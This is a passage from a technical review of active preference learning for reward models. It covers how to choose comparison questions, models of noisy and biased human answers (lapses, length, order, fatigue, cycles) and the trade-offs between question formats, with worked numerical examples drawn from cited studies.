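Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when two options are very different, because they lose a common ground for comparison. As in Jamieson and Nowak's ranking problem, the user tends to prefer whichever option, p or q, is closer to an ideal point w. The usual model is

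P(p preferred to q) = σ(k(‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²)).

The choice of k determines which questions look best. If k is constant, moving the options apart along the same line makes the answer more certain without limit, so the system favours distant pairs. If k is inversely proportional to the distance between the options, only the user's position relative to the midpoint between the options matters. If k shrinks exponentially with the distance, the system favours one fixed separation.

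Nadagouda and colleagues propose a confidence-aware model, in which people judge an option less precisely the further it is from their ideal. The noise in each judgement has a standard deviation proportional to the squared distance, which leads to

P(p preferred to q) = σ( (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)) ).

Suppose someone wants a robot to move at 6 metres per second and the system's best guess is 5. The table shows how often the person picks the speed closer to 6, with σ₀ = 0.3 and k set so that the two models agree on the middle row.

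| Speeds compared | Constant k | Confidence-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 58% | 71% |
| 4 and 6 | 97% | 97% |
| 0 and 10 | over 99.9% | 84% |

A system using the second model would choose the middle question. But the formula does not always make answers unreliable when the options are nearly identical. If one option is exactly the person's ideal, the log-odds are 1/σ₀ whatever the other option is, so the person would choose 6 over 5.99 as reliably as 6 over 0.

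Their method, Info-Synth, constructs the best question directly instead of searching a pool:

1. Put the midpoint of the two options at the current estimate of the user's ideal point, so that either answer is equally likely.
2. Separate the options along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain.
3. Search over a single number, the separation, for the value that makes the user's answer most predictable once the ideal point is known.

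Steps 1 and 3 correspond to the two terms of expected information gain. The best separation between the two options shrinks in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, because the model's log-odds depend only on the ratio of the options' distances from the ideal point. A system that starts by comparing 4 with 6 will compare 4.95 with 5.05 once it is twenty times more certain. Info-Synth therefore avoids near-identical options early on and uses them later.

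When the options have to come from a fixed dataset, Info-Synth shortlists pairs that resemble the ideal question and computes information gain only for those. On one randomly selected user's stored choices between summaries of Reddit posts, it predicted preferences about as accurately as a search over all pairs and took much less time per question. On synthetic data it did better than an existing method at the higher of two noise levels and about the same at the lower one, although the existing method was not designed for this response model. Info-Synth also gave the lowest tracking errors when used to tune the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. These tests support the claim that it saves computation, but they do not test whether people lose confidence when options are far apart, a claim that Nadagouda and colleagues support with illustrations rather than measurements.

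### Differences too small to notice

In all the models so far, people are at least slightly more likely to choose the better option, however small the difference, so enough answers will reveal the order of any set of options. In the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1956 theory, however, a person notices a difference only if it exceeds a limit of discernibility. Otherwise, the person treats the options as equal and does not favour the better one.

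Suppose the limit in the cup example is 0.3 and people guess when the margin is smaller. The near-tie has a margin of 0.25, so even thousands of repetitions would not show which option is better. The question (0,2) has a margin of 0.5, so one answer reveals the sign of the same weight. If the pool has no such question, a third option can help. Let option C be 0.2 worse than the worse of the two near-tied options. People cannot distinguish C from that option, but they can distinguish it from the better one, which is 0.45 away. Comparing C with each of the near-tied options therefore shows which of the two is better.

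People may also be unable to choose because the options are good in different ways. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that forcing a choice between incomparable options makes a respondent appear irrational. The person may choose at random and reverse the choice next time. A system that assumes people can compare any two options then attributes the reversals to limited rationality. Ordinary preference data for language models have this problem because annotators have to pick one of the answers.

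If two options are equally good, a noticeable improvement to one makes people choose it, but if the options are incomparable, people may still be unable to choose. The "Can't decide" button in the robot study covered both cases. A system that codes every such answer as a tie will predict a clear choice after the improvement even when the options are incomparable. To separate the two cases, it would need to ask follow-up questions with one option improved.

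### Avoiding hard questions

Expected information gain penalises questions that a person would answer at random. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* stresses that this preference for easy questions comes from the objective itself, not an added heuristic. Bıyık and colleagues tested the objective in simulations and with people and a Fetch robot. Users found the questions easier than those chosen by volume removal, and the system learned the reward faster.

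The questions were especially easy at the start of learning because, while very different rewards are still plausible, a question can be easy for the person even though the system can't predict the answer. Once the system has estimated both weights in the cup example to within about 0.1, the near-tie scores 2.3 times as high as the clear question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing questions by information gain therefore postpones the hard ones until late in the session, when the person may be tired. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule offers a remedy, because the amount it subtracts can differ between questions. A designer could subtract more for questions that take longer or resemble earlier ones.

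Kadokawa and colleagues' system, DAPPER, instead trains the robot to produce movements that people can tell apart. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a new policy from scratch on a reward that gives 40% of the weight to the learned preferences and 60% to discriminability, the predicted ease of ranking its movements against those of earlier policies.
2. Ask ten questions that compare the new policy with earlier ones.
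3. Fit the preference reward to the clear choices only.
4. Use all the answers, including "Can't decide", to train a discriminator, a network that predicts which pairs people can rank. It supplies the discriminability reward in the next round.

The discriminator also filters the questions by choosing each earlier policy with probability proportional to exp(αD), where D is the predicted chance that a person can rank the pair. The experiments set α to 0.001, and D lies between 0 and 1, so the easiest comparison was at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the hardest. If the experiments used the formula as published, the filter had almost no effect, and the benefit came from the way DAPPER trained its policies.

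The tests of learning speed used a simulated annotator that always chose correctly if the gap between two movements exceeded a threshold, and otherwise could not decide. At the highest of the three main thresholds, DAPPER needed the fewest questions. Without the discriminability reward, it needed more than three times as many, and a method that compared movements from a single policy failed to learn the target within 2,000 questions. Kadokawa and colleagues report an overall reduction of about 90% in the number of questions, but DAPPER still needs hundreds.

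Part of that saving comes from the more varied movements that training from scratch produces, rather than from asking easier questions. DAPPER also did better than the single-policy method when the threshold was zero and the annotator could rank every pair. The simulation also understates how useful near-ties are. It makes every pair below the threshold useless for learning the reward, but the human participants ranked about 40% of the closest pairs and were usually right.

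In another test, the vision-language model GPT-5 replaced the human annotator. With DAPPER, 24% of pairs had no clear label, and the remaining labels were 85% accurate. With the single-policy method, 47% had no clear label, and the rest were 62% accurate. DAPPER's drawback is the wait while it trains each new policy, which took 12 to 13 minutes. People in the human study took about seven seconds per question, so answering ten questions would take only about 70 seconds.

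### Asking which comparison is easier

A system can also ask people directly which comparisons are easier. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the distinguishability query, in which a person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to distinguish, and then gives a preference for that pair only. In the cup example, someone who sees the clear question and the near-tie together would probably call the clear one easier. This suggests that they care more about keeping the cup upright than about a shorter path. A single ordinary choice cannot show this. They then say they want the cup upright, and never have to answer the near-tie.

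The system still does not know whether the person prefers the shorter path. The format therefore suits goals that depend on how strong preferences are better than it suits ordering every pair. Feng and colleagues combine it with a rule that selects questions by balancing how informative they are against how easy they are to answer. They report promising results on standard benchmarks, particularly in classical control tasks, where preference strength matters most. They expect the format to reduce mental effort, but a person has to watch four trajectories instead of two, so any reduction depends on how much of the effort goes into deciding rather than watching.

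Cui and Sato (2020), in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, had used a similar question to sort items into two classes. Suppose a developer wants to label comments as acceptable or unacceptable. People first compare comments by how uncertain their labels are, which identifies a small set of borderline cases. They then compare every other comment with this set, and a majority vote decides its label. According to the paper's analysis, 35 borderline comments are enough if people make mistakes in at most 40% of these comparisons. The method labels the borderline comments at random, so nobody has to decide which class the hardest cases belong to. This adds few errors when the dataset is large.

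### Proposals that are hard to check

An assistant that suggests an edit to a program or a text also asks a question, because the user has to accept or reject the edit. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, argue that users tend to reject large changes because checking them takes too much effort. Their response model is

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)]),

where ΔV is how much the user would gain from the change, d is its size, g increases with size, κ is the rationality coefficient, and ρ measures how strongly size discourages this user. In the models above, difficulty makes answers random or leads people to abstain. Here it pushes them towards "no", so a rejection may mean that the edit was bad or just that it was too large to check.

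To separate the two explanations, the assistant has to learn ρ. One answer gives κ²g(d)²p(1 − p) of information about ρ, where p is the probability that the user accepts the edit. Answers about tiny edits give little information because the edit's size hardly affects the answer, and answers about huge edits give little because the user is almost certain to reject them. Zhu and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the most informative size is always one at which the user is more likely to reject than accept. In their example, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, the gain equals d and g(d) = d². The user is equally likely to accept or reject at d = 2. The information about ρ peaks at d ≈ 3, where it is three times as high as at d = 2 and the user accepts only 17% of the time. Information about the gain is highest at d = 2, so the best question again depends on what the assistant needs to know.

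Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, plans two proposals ahead, computing how each possible response would change its beliefs. In one simulated task, the assistant had five proposals to guide a user through a branching network to a preferred goal. When large changes were hard to check, PROSE-PLAN succeeded in 52% of 200 runs. A planner that learned the same user parameters but looked only one step ahead succeeded in 22%, and one given the user's true parameters succeeded in 99%. When changes were easier to check, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage.

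A second task shows that the gain comes from planning to learn from the user's responses. PROSE-PLAN always began with a small proposal that tested which goal the user preferred, and it succeeded in 82% of runs. A planner that also looked two steps ahead, but did not account for what it would learn from the first response, never made the test and succeeded in 56%. All the users were simulated and followed the assumed response model, so these results show the value of planning if larger proposals discourage people as the model assumes. Zhu and colleagues base that assumption on research into status-quo bias and cognitive load.

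### When a near-tie is worth asking

A system that must order every pair correctly has to ask about near-ties, unless the pool contains a question with a larger contrast in the same feature, which is also easier to answer. A system that only needs a good policy can stop once the answers show that a wrong choice would lose little reward. In the cup example, finding which option in the near-tie is better takes at least 274 answers. This lower bound falls to about 32 if the system only has to establish that the margin is below 1, and to 29 if people may also say they cannot tell.

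Near-ties also give less information if people answer them more randomly than the model predicts, and a small difference is enough to remove their advantage. In the cup example, the near-tie gives no more information per answer than the clear question if people pick the better option 54% of the time instead of 56%. A developer would need about 2,500 answers to measure that rate with a standard error of one percentage point, more than the design would ever allocate to that question. It is more practical to pool many near-ties and compare people's consistency on them with the model's prediction.

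A "cannot tell" button is useful if people press it less often as the margin grows, because the abstention rate then measures the margin. It is also useful on near-ties if people would otherwise guess. Abstentions provide much less information about the reward if people press the button because they are tired or the texts are long. A developer can check this by taking pairs of similar length and comparing the abstention rate when the estimated margin is small with the rate when it is large. If the rates are the same, the abstentions reflect the respondent's patience, and the system should not treat them as ties.

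## Wrong response models and systematic biases

The designs described so far use a response model to calculate how useful each answer would be. But the Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for people clicking without reading, favouring longer texts or getting tired. When the model is wrong, more answers make the estimate more precise without making it correct, and the size of the error depends on which questions the system asks.

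### The best-fitting wrong model

Let pᵢ be the rate at which people actually choose the first option in question i, and πᵢ the question's share of the answers. As answers accumulate, the maximum-likelihood weights approach the θ that minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ KL(pᵢ‖σ(zᵢᵀθ)).

If some θ reproduces every choice rate, the sum is zero at that θ and the shares don't matter. If none does, the estimate is a compromise, and the shares determine which questions it fits best. Econometricians call this compromise the pseudo-true value, and Halbert White worked out much of its theory in 1982.

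Suppose a respondent lapses, or answers at random, 10% of the time, and the true reward slope is 0.5 per unit of a single feature. When two options differ by x units, the respondent picks the better one with probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(0.5x). A developer fits a Bradley–Terry model without lapses, using questions that all have the same x.

| Feature difference | Better option chosen | Fitted slope | Standard error after 1,000 answers | Standard errors from the true slope |
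|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 0.45 | 0.065 | 0.8 |
| 4.8 | 87.5% | 0.41 | 0.020 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 93.4% | 0.33 | 0.016 | 10.6 |

At a difference of 8, an attentive person would pick the worse option 1.8% of the time, but this person does so 6.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can explain the extra errors only as a weaker preference. The design in the middle row is optimal for a slope of 0.5 because it gives a margin of 2.4, but its narrow confidence interval excludes the true value. The least efficient design has the smallest bias, and its interval is wide enough to include the true value.

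Adapting the questions makes this worse. The developer who starts at a difference of 4.8 gets a slope of 0.41, concludes that the best difference is 5.9, asks questions at that difference and gets a slope of 0.38. If each round uses only the latest fit, the process settles at a difference of 6.5 and a slope of 0.37. Robust standard errors, which allow for a wrong model, don't help because they measure uncertainty around the pseudo-true value.

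A slope that is too small still ranks every pair correctly when there is only one feature, but with several features it can distort the trade-offs between them. In the cup example, the person would accept a path up to 8 units longer to keep the cup upright. If the person lapses 10% of the time and the system asks (1,0) and (0,1), the fitted weights give a limit of 7.5 units. If the system asks (4,0) instead of (1,0), the limit falls to 3.3 units, and the robot spills coffee to avoid detours that the person would have accepted.

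### How much a small model error matters

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of people leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They studied demonstrations, but much of the argument also applies to comparisons.

Hong and colleagues' negative result holds for any task with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible human who behaves arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's action probabilities at exactly the actions in the dataset. They consider such a person unlikely, since a real person who differed from the model at those actions would also differ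 at similar ones.

Their positive result assumes that the log-likelihood curves downwards in the reward parameters at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour. They require this curvature of both the assumed model and the real person. A respondent who lapses doesn't satisfy the condition, because the log-probability of a wrong answer levels off instead of falling indefinitely. With many answers, however, the bound needs only the fitted model's curvature between the estimate and the truth:

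1. The estimate minimises the average loss, so moving from it to the true parameters raises the loss by at least c/2 times the squared distance.
2. That rise equals the KL divergence at the true parameters minus the KL divergence at the estimate.
3. The second divergence cannot be negative, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times the first.

The curvature c is the Fisher information of the design under the assumed model. An informative design therefore reduces the effect of a model error, unless it concentrates on questions where the error is larger. In the lapse example, differences of 8 give 4.8 times as much information as differences of 1, but about 120 times the KL divergence.

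The experiments support the positive result. In simulated grids and a lunar-landing game, the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed model approached the simulated person's behaviour. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. A model that imitated them more closely gave a better estimate of the landing pad's position. That test used a network trained on the ten players' combined data as the "true" human. It therefore shows a smooth relationship between model error and reward error for one average player.

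*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a person's bias can help a system infer their reward if the system models the bias correctly. In the paper's driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward the driver had. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, they left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, which revealed about half of the available information. When people compare options, errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model help in the same way, because they show how strong a preference is.

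The benefit disappears if the system assumes the wrong kind of person. Treating a short-sighted simulated human as noisy could give a worse estimate than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In many cases, Chan and colleagues got better estimates by modelling the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. They simulated all the humans because they could not choose a real person's biases or check that person's true reward.

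Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied a simpler error, a wrong rationality coefficient, and found that setting it too high did much more damage than setting it too low. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 4. Under the true reward, that answer has a probability of 12% with a coefficient of 0.5, 1.8% with a coefficient of 1, and 0.03% with a coefficient of 2. At 2, a single such mistake nearly rules out the true reward.

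Ghosal and colleagues estimated the coefficient by telling people which reward to pursue and recording how well they did on five questions for each of four rewards. The fitted coefficient improved reward learning even for people with systematic biases. It also changed which kind of feedback the active learner requested, so an error in the coefficient affects both the choice of questions and the interpretation of the answers.

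### Length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length on expert judgements. A language model answered 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared the answers. The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 67% of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons based on pairs they had already judged. The "excellent" answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the excellent answer in the first round as much as it hurt it in the second, about 66% of its original advantage over chance is associated with length. The interval around this estimate is wide, from about 44% to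 94%, and doesn't account for several comparisons sharing a task. Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't a pure measure of bias, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed more than the length.

A response model can include length as an extra feature. The two win rates correspond to log-odds of 0.30 for quality and 0.56 for being the longer answer. A feature that records only which answer is longer may be enough, since in the original data the excellent or better answer's win rate did not rise steadily with the difference in word count.

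The effects of quality and length are hard to separate because the better answer is almost always the longer one. If this holds in 99.3% of pairs, estimating the effect of quality takes about 36 times as many human judgments as it would if the longer answer were better in half the pairs. A system that treats the weight on length as unknown would therefore request pairs in which the better answer is shorter. If length isn't among the features, the system attributes its effect to quality, and its model gives no reason to request such pairs.

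### Order and context

An option's position can also influence the choice. In 1987, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported that Americans choosing the most important qualities in a child from a printed list picked items more often when those items were near the top. The standard model for comparisons adds a constant α to the log-odds of choosing the option in the first position, much like home advantage in sport.

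With α = 0.5, the log-odds of choosing the better option in the cup example's near-tie are 0.75 if it always comes first and −0.25 if it always comes second. Some algorithms repeatedly compare the current best option with a challenger. If the interface always puts the current best first, a challenger that is better by 0.25 loses 56% of the time. Randomising the order removes nearly all of this bias, since the average choice rate then implies a margin of 0.235, close to the true 0.25. Using each order equally often also lets the system estimate α with almost no loss of precision in the other weights.

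The other options on offer can also change a choice. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding an option clearly worse than one of two products, but not clearly worse than the other, draws people towards the first. The Plackett–Luce model for rankings cannot represent this effect, because it assumes that an extra option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. Showing only two options at a time avoids the problem within a question, but earlier questions can have a similar effect. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that the trade-offs people had recently seen influenced how good a later trade-off looked. In an adaptive design, earlier answers determine which trade-offs people see, so two people with the same preferences can see different ones after a single chance difference in their answers. Researchers can measure the effect by mixing in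 unrelated questions or asking some of the same questions in a different order.

### Choices that form a cycle

A reward function can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi explain in their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), that such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Tversky produced cycles in 1969 by offering gambles to participants he had selected because they were prone to them. They chose the larger prize when two gambles had almost the same odds, but the better odds when the odds were far apart. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that most such data could also come from people whose preferences are consistent at any one moment but vary over time.

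Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. If we ask all three questions equally often, the fitted model gives the three options the same reward. If we ask only about A and B and about B and C, the model fits the answers perfectly but predicts that people will choose A over C 84% of the time, when they actually do so 30% of the time. Methods that skip a comparison because earlier answers imply the result, as Jamieson and Nowak's does, would miss this error, even though a dozen answers about A and C would usually be enough to reveal it.

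If the cycles are real, the system needs a different goal. Raheja and Pochhi describe one such goal, Nash learning, which looks for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. In the example, this policy picks each option a third of the time. Without features to link the comparisons, the system has to learn a separate choice rate for every pair. With 100 options, that is 4,950 rates instead of 99 reward differences.

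### Attention and fatigue

People who compare two complicated options may consider only some of the differences. Suppose the robot asks whether a person would accept a path four units longer to keep the cup upright. The true margin in favour of the upright cup is 1, so someone who considers both features says yes 73% of the time, but someone who notices only the path length says yes 27% of the time. From the second person's answers, the system infers that a short path matters more to them than avoiding spilled coffee.

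*Asking Smarter Questions* represents attention by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that

P(A) = σ(Σₗ βₗwₗzₗ),

where wₗ is the feature's reward weight, zₗ is the difference between the options in that feature, and βₗ = 0 if the person ignores it. The robot first learns from demonstrations, and the method sorts the features into those that the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter for the task. It then constructs a prior that keeps the estimates for the well-taught features, assumes nothing about the neglected ones and sets the irrelevant ones close to zero. Since nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, expected information gain selects questions about them. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on.

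In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the prior improved the reward by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with ordinary active learning. In a study with 12 people, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. People also found questions with explanations easier. However, the study gave the system the correct sorting of features, so it did not test what happens when the sorting is wrong.

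In the simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked early and then declined. Someone who considers only the distance to a laptop gives the robot no information about how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant raised the same problem and was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The explanations would therefore have to cover more features as the session continues, but the study did not test this.

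Fatigue can make people's answers less consistent during a session. In 1994, Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found signs of this in travel surveys, where choices became noisier as people answered more questions. In 2012, Stephane Hess, David Hensher and Daly found little evidence of fatigue in several other surveys, so a developer should measure it rather than assume it. The usual model lets the rationality coefficient change with the question's position in the session.

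Ignoring fatigue is most harmful when question order depends on content. If a system learns the weight for the upright cup while the person is fresh, and the weight for the shorter path after the coefficient has fallen from 1 to 0.7, it estimates the weights as 2 and 0.175. The robot then accepts detours of up to 11.4 units instead of 8. Choosing questions by expected information gain tends to produce this order, because it leaves near-ties until late. Mixing the two kinds of question spreads the fatigue over both weights, and repeating some early questions near the end shows how much the person's consistency has changed.

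### A separate coefficient for each answer

Instead of modelling each bias, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give less weight to answers that look biased. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The rationality coefficient for that answer is then

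β = σ(k(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls as D passes it. The score depends on the response the person chose. Someone who avoids the bias in a misleading question therefore keeps a high coefficient.

Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They created the preference labels themselves, with three favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the correct answer. Training a language model with a fixed coefficient reduced its rate of correct answers from 42.4% to 1.8%. Training it with varying coefficients instead raised the rate to 67.6%, and its score on a general test of truthfulness barely changed.

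The fixed coefficients failed because multiplying every label by the same factor only rescales the reward. If three of four labels favour the biased answer, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its label's coefficient is more than three times that of the others. With five biased labels for each correct one, the ratio has to exceed five, and accuracy in that test fell to 53.5%.

The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, training with varying coefficients raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples per bias to correct cases where the judge was systematically wrong. They set k and t using known correct answers, which a developer working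 on questions of taste would not have. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which human preferences to discount.

A low coefficient treats bias as noise, although bias pushes answers in a particular direction. If people tend to prefer longer texts, then choosing the shorter text is unusually strong evidence in its favour. A model with a length feature accounts for this, whereas the coefficient formula can give the answer full weight at most.

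The method changes how the system learns from answers it already has, and using it to choose questions would take further work. Because β depends on the answer, the formulas for the two answers give probabilities that don't add up to one. For example, with a margin of 2 and a β of 0.9 for choosing A and 0.2 for choosing B, they give 0.86 and 0.40. To calculate expected information gain, a designer would first have to turn the weighting rule into a response model whose probabilities add up to one.

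### Choosing questions to measure a bias

Economists often want to measure the bias itself. One example is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In a simple model, someone values an even chance of winning G or losing L at (G − λL)/2, where λ is the weight on losses. They tend to accept an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 if λ is below 2 and to reject it if λ is above 2. If λ could be anywhere from 1 to 3, this is a good first question, and the next can test whether λ is above or below 1.5 or 2.5, depending on the answer. Five answers from someone who never erred would narrow the range to a width of about 0.06.

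A system that assumes λ = 1 would calculate that asking provides little information, because it predicts that people will accept such a good bet. The questions that best reveal a bias are often those whose answers a model without that bias predicts with confidence.

Measuring time preferences requires pairs of questions, because a single answer cannot show whether someone has a special preference for immediate rewards. One question asks people to choose between $50 today and $60 in four weeks, and the other delays both payments by a year. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate makes the same choice in both, but someone with that preference may take the $50 in the first and wait for the $60 in the second.

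*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (Toubia et al., 2013) presents an adaptive method for measuring time and risk preferences. The method chooses each question for the information it is expected to give about the parameters, allows for response errors, and uses other people's answers to improve each person's estimates. In an online experiment, these estimates predicted choices in a separate task better than those from a standard fixed questionnaire that took about as long.

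Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg, Stephanie Wang and Colin Camerer later developed Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE), which selects questions by expected information gain. Using it with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, they found that about half gave losses less weight than equal gains. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that a large majority gave losses more weight. Chapman and colleagues report that DOSE was faster than standard methods and gave more accurate and stable estimates. Both systems still assume a particular formula for the bias, so a wrong formula can cause errors in the same way as a missing lapse rate.

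### Comparing the defences

The most direct defence is a richer response model. Christiano and colleagues' model includes a 10% chance that the person lapses and answers at random. This limits the damage from any one mistake, because an answer can change the odds between two rewards by a factor of at most 19. Lapses also lower the most informative margin from 2.4 to about 2.0, and an answer there gives about 40% less information than one from a person who never lapses.

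If the lapse rate is unknown, questions at a single feature difference can't identify it, because one choice rate can't determine both a slope and a lapse rate. Optimal designs often use only as many different questions as the model has weights, which leaves no additional questions to test the model. Very easy questions provide the missing information. At a difference of 16 units, an attentive person almost never errs, so nearly all mistakes are lapses. Suppose the developer collects 200 of 1,000 answers at that difference and the rest at 4.8. The fitted slope is then centred on the correct value of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.05. The interval is more than twice as wide as the simple model's, but the typical error is about half as large.

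Learning the biases from data would avoid having to list them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored this for demonstrations in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Hong and colleagues summarise the work as finding this difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited, and Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural network being less reliable than exact planning. A flexible model can often explain the same choices by either an unusual reward or an unusual bias, so separating the two requires outside information.

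A robust design keeps the simple model but chooses questions for which the model's errors matter less. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the fitted slope in the lapse example, which includes both bias and random error.

| Feature difference | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
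| 4.8 | 0.11 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 0.169 |

Of these five differences, 3 is best with 100 answers, 2 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000. Collecting more answers reduces random error but not bias, so avoiding bias matters more as the number of answers grows. George Box and Norman Draper made a similar point about experimental design in 1959. But small differences limit bias here only because lapses distort clear questions the most. If people instead guess whenever a difference is too small to notice, small differences give the worst estimates. A robust design therefore needs a list of plausible ways the response model could be wrong, and spreading the questions over several differences protects against more of them.

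Reserving some of the budget for random questions requires no such list. Even if 10% of the answers come from random questions and add nothing to the estimate, its standard error rises by only about 5%. The random questions give the developer a fair sample of the pool, including comparisons the design would have skipped. The developer can also reweight the other answers to match the pool, provided every question had a known, non-zero chance of selection. The fit then approaches the version of the wrong model that best predicts answers across the pool, although a few answers with very large weights can make it unstable.

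The random answers can also serve as a held-out test if the developer keeps them out of the fit. Accuracy alone is a weak test because different models can predict the same choice for every pair, as those with slopes of 0.33 and 0.5 do in the lapse example. Comparing predicted probabilities with observed choice rates is better, but the number of answers needed depends on the question. A model fitted at a difference of 8 predicts 58% for a difference of 1, where the real rate is 61%. Detecting this gap at two standard errors takes about 1,200 answers. At a difference of 16, the model predicts errors 0.5% of the time, but people make them 5% of the time, which 100 answers would usually reveal. A developer should therefore add some very easy questions to the random ones.

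Testing a model's predictions on held-out human judgments cannot reveal a bias that those judgments share. A reward model that favours long answers will predict the choices of people who also favour them, and its errors will look like ordinary noise. To find the bias, the developer has to vary the length while keeping the content as similar as possible and see whether the choices change.

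## Choosing the form of the question and the person who answers

Besides choosing which pair to ask about, a developer decides what form the question takes, such as a choice, a ranking or a slider, and who answers it. A ranking gives more information than a single choice but takes longer, and an expert makes fewer mistakes than a crowdworker but charges more. To weigh these trade-offs, *Beyond Labels* divides each question's expected information gain by the time, money or mental effort it is expected to take, and selects the question with the highest ratio.

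### Choices and rankings

The system in *Beyond Labels* learns to classify words as positive or negative. It can ask a person to label one word, to pick the most positive (or most negative) word in a set and label it, or to rank the whole set and mark where the positive words end.

The researchers timed people recruited online as they answered the two longer forms of question, using sets of two to eight words. For a set of K words, picking took 4.01 + 0.63K seconds on average (83 participants) and ranking took −0.32 + 4.41K seconds (63 participants). Set size explained only 11% of the variation in picking times and 37% in ranking times, so the formulas are useful for planning a budget but not for predicting how long a single answer will take. The last column of the table multiplies the time per question by the number of questions.

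| Question | Most bits one answer can carry | Seconds | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick from four words and label | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needs the fewest questions by far, but picking takes about the same total time. According to the paper's information rates, picking works best with three words, while rankings keep improving up to ten, the largest set considered. The paper reports that choosing questions by information rate cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with active labelling. Nobody was timed on ten words, so the time for sets of that size is extrapolated. The annotators in the learning experiments were simulated from real word ratings, on the assumption that people judge each word as carefully in a set of ten as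 in a set of two.

The time formulas also leave out people who fail quality checks, which removed 18 of 101 participants from the picking data and 38 from the ranking data. If a developer pays these people and discards their answers, the time rises from 51 to 62 minutes for picking and from 55 to 88 minutes for ranking.

Learning a reward from comparisons needs no labels, and we can calculate directly how much information each form of question gives. If the options are about equally good and drawn at random from a large pool, picking the best of K gives information proportional to (K − 1)/K. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking gives the sum of the information from its successive picks, from K options down to two. The table sets the information from one pairwise comparison to 1 and uses the times measured for words.

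| Question | Information | Information per second, one-word options | Information per option read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the best of four | 1.5 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| Rank four | 3.8 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| Rank eight | 10.6 | 1.59 | 2.6 |

With single words, the forms of question yield similar amounts of information per second. With long texts, people spend most of their time reading, so the last column is a better guide. Picking the best of four is then worse than comparing pairs, because the person reads four texts and reports only one fact about them. Ranking gets more information from the same reading. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at a time.

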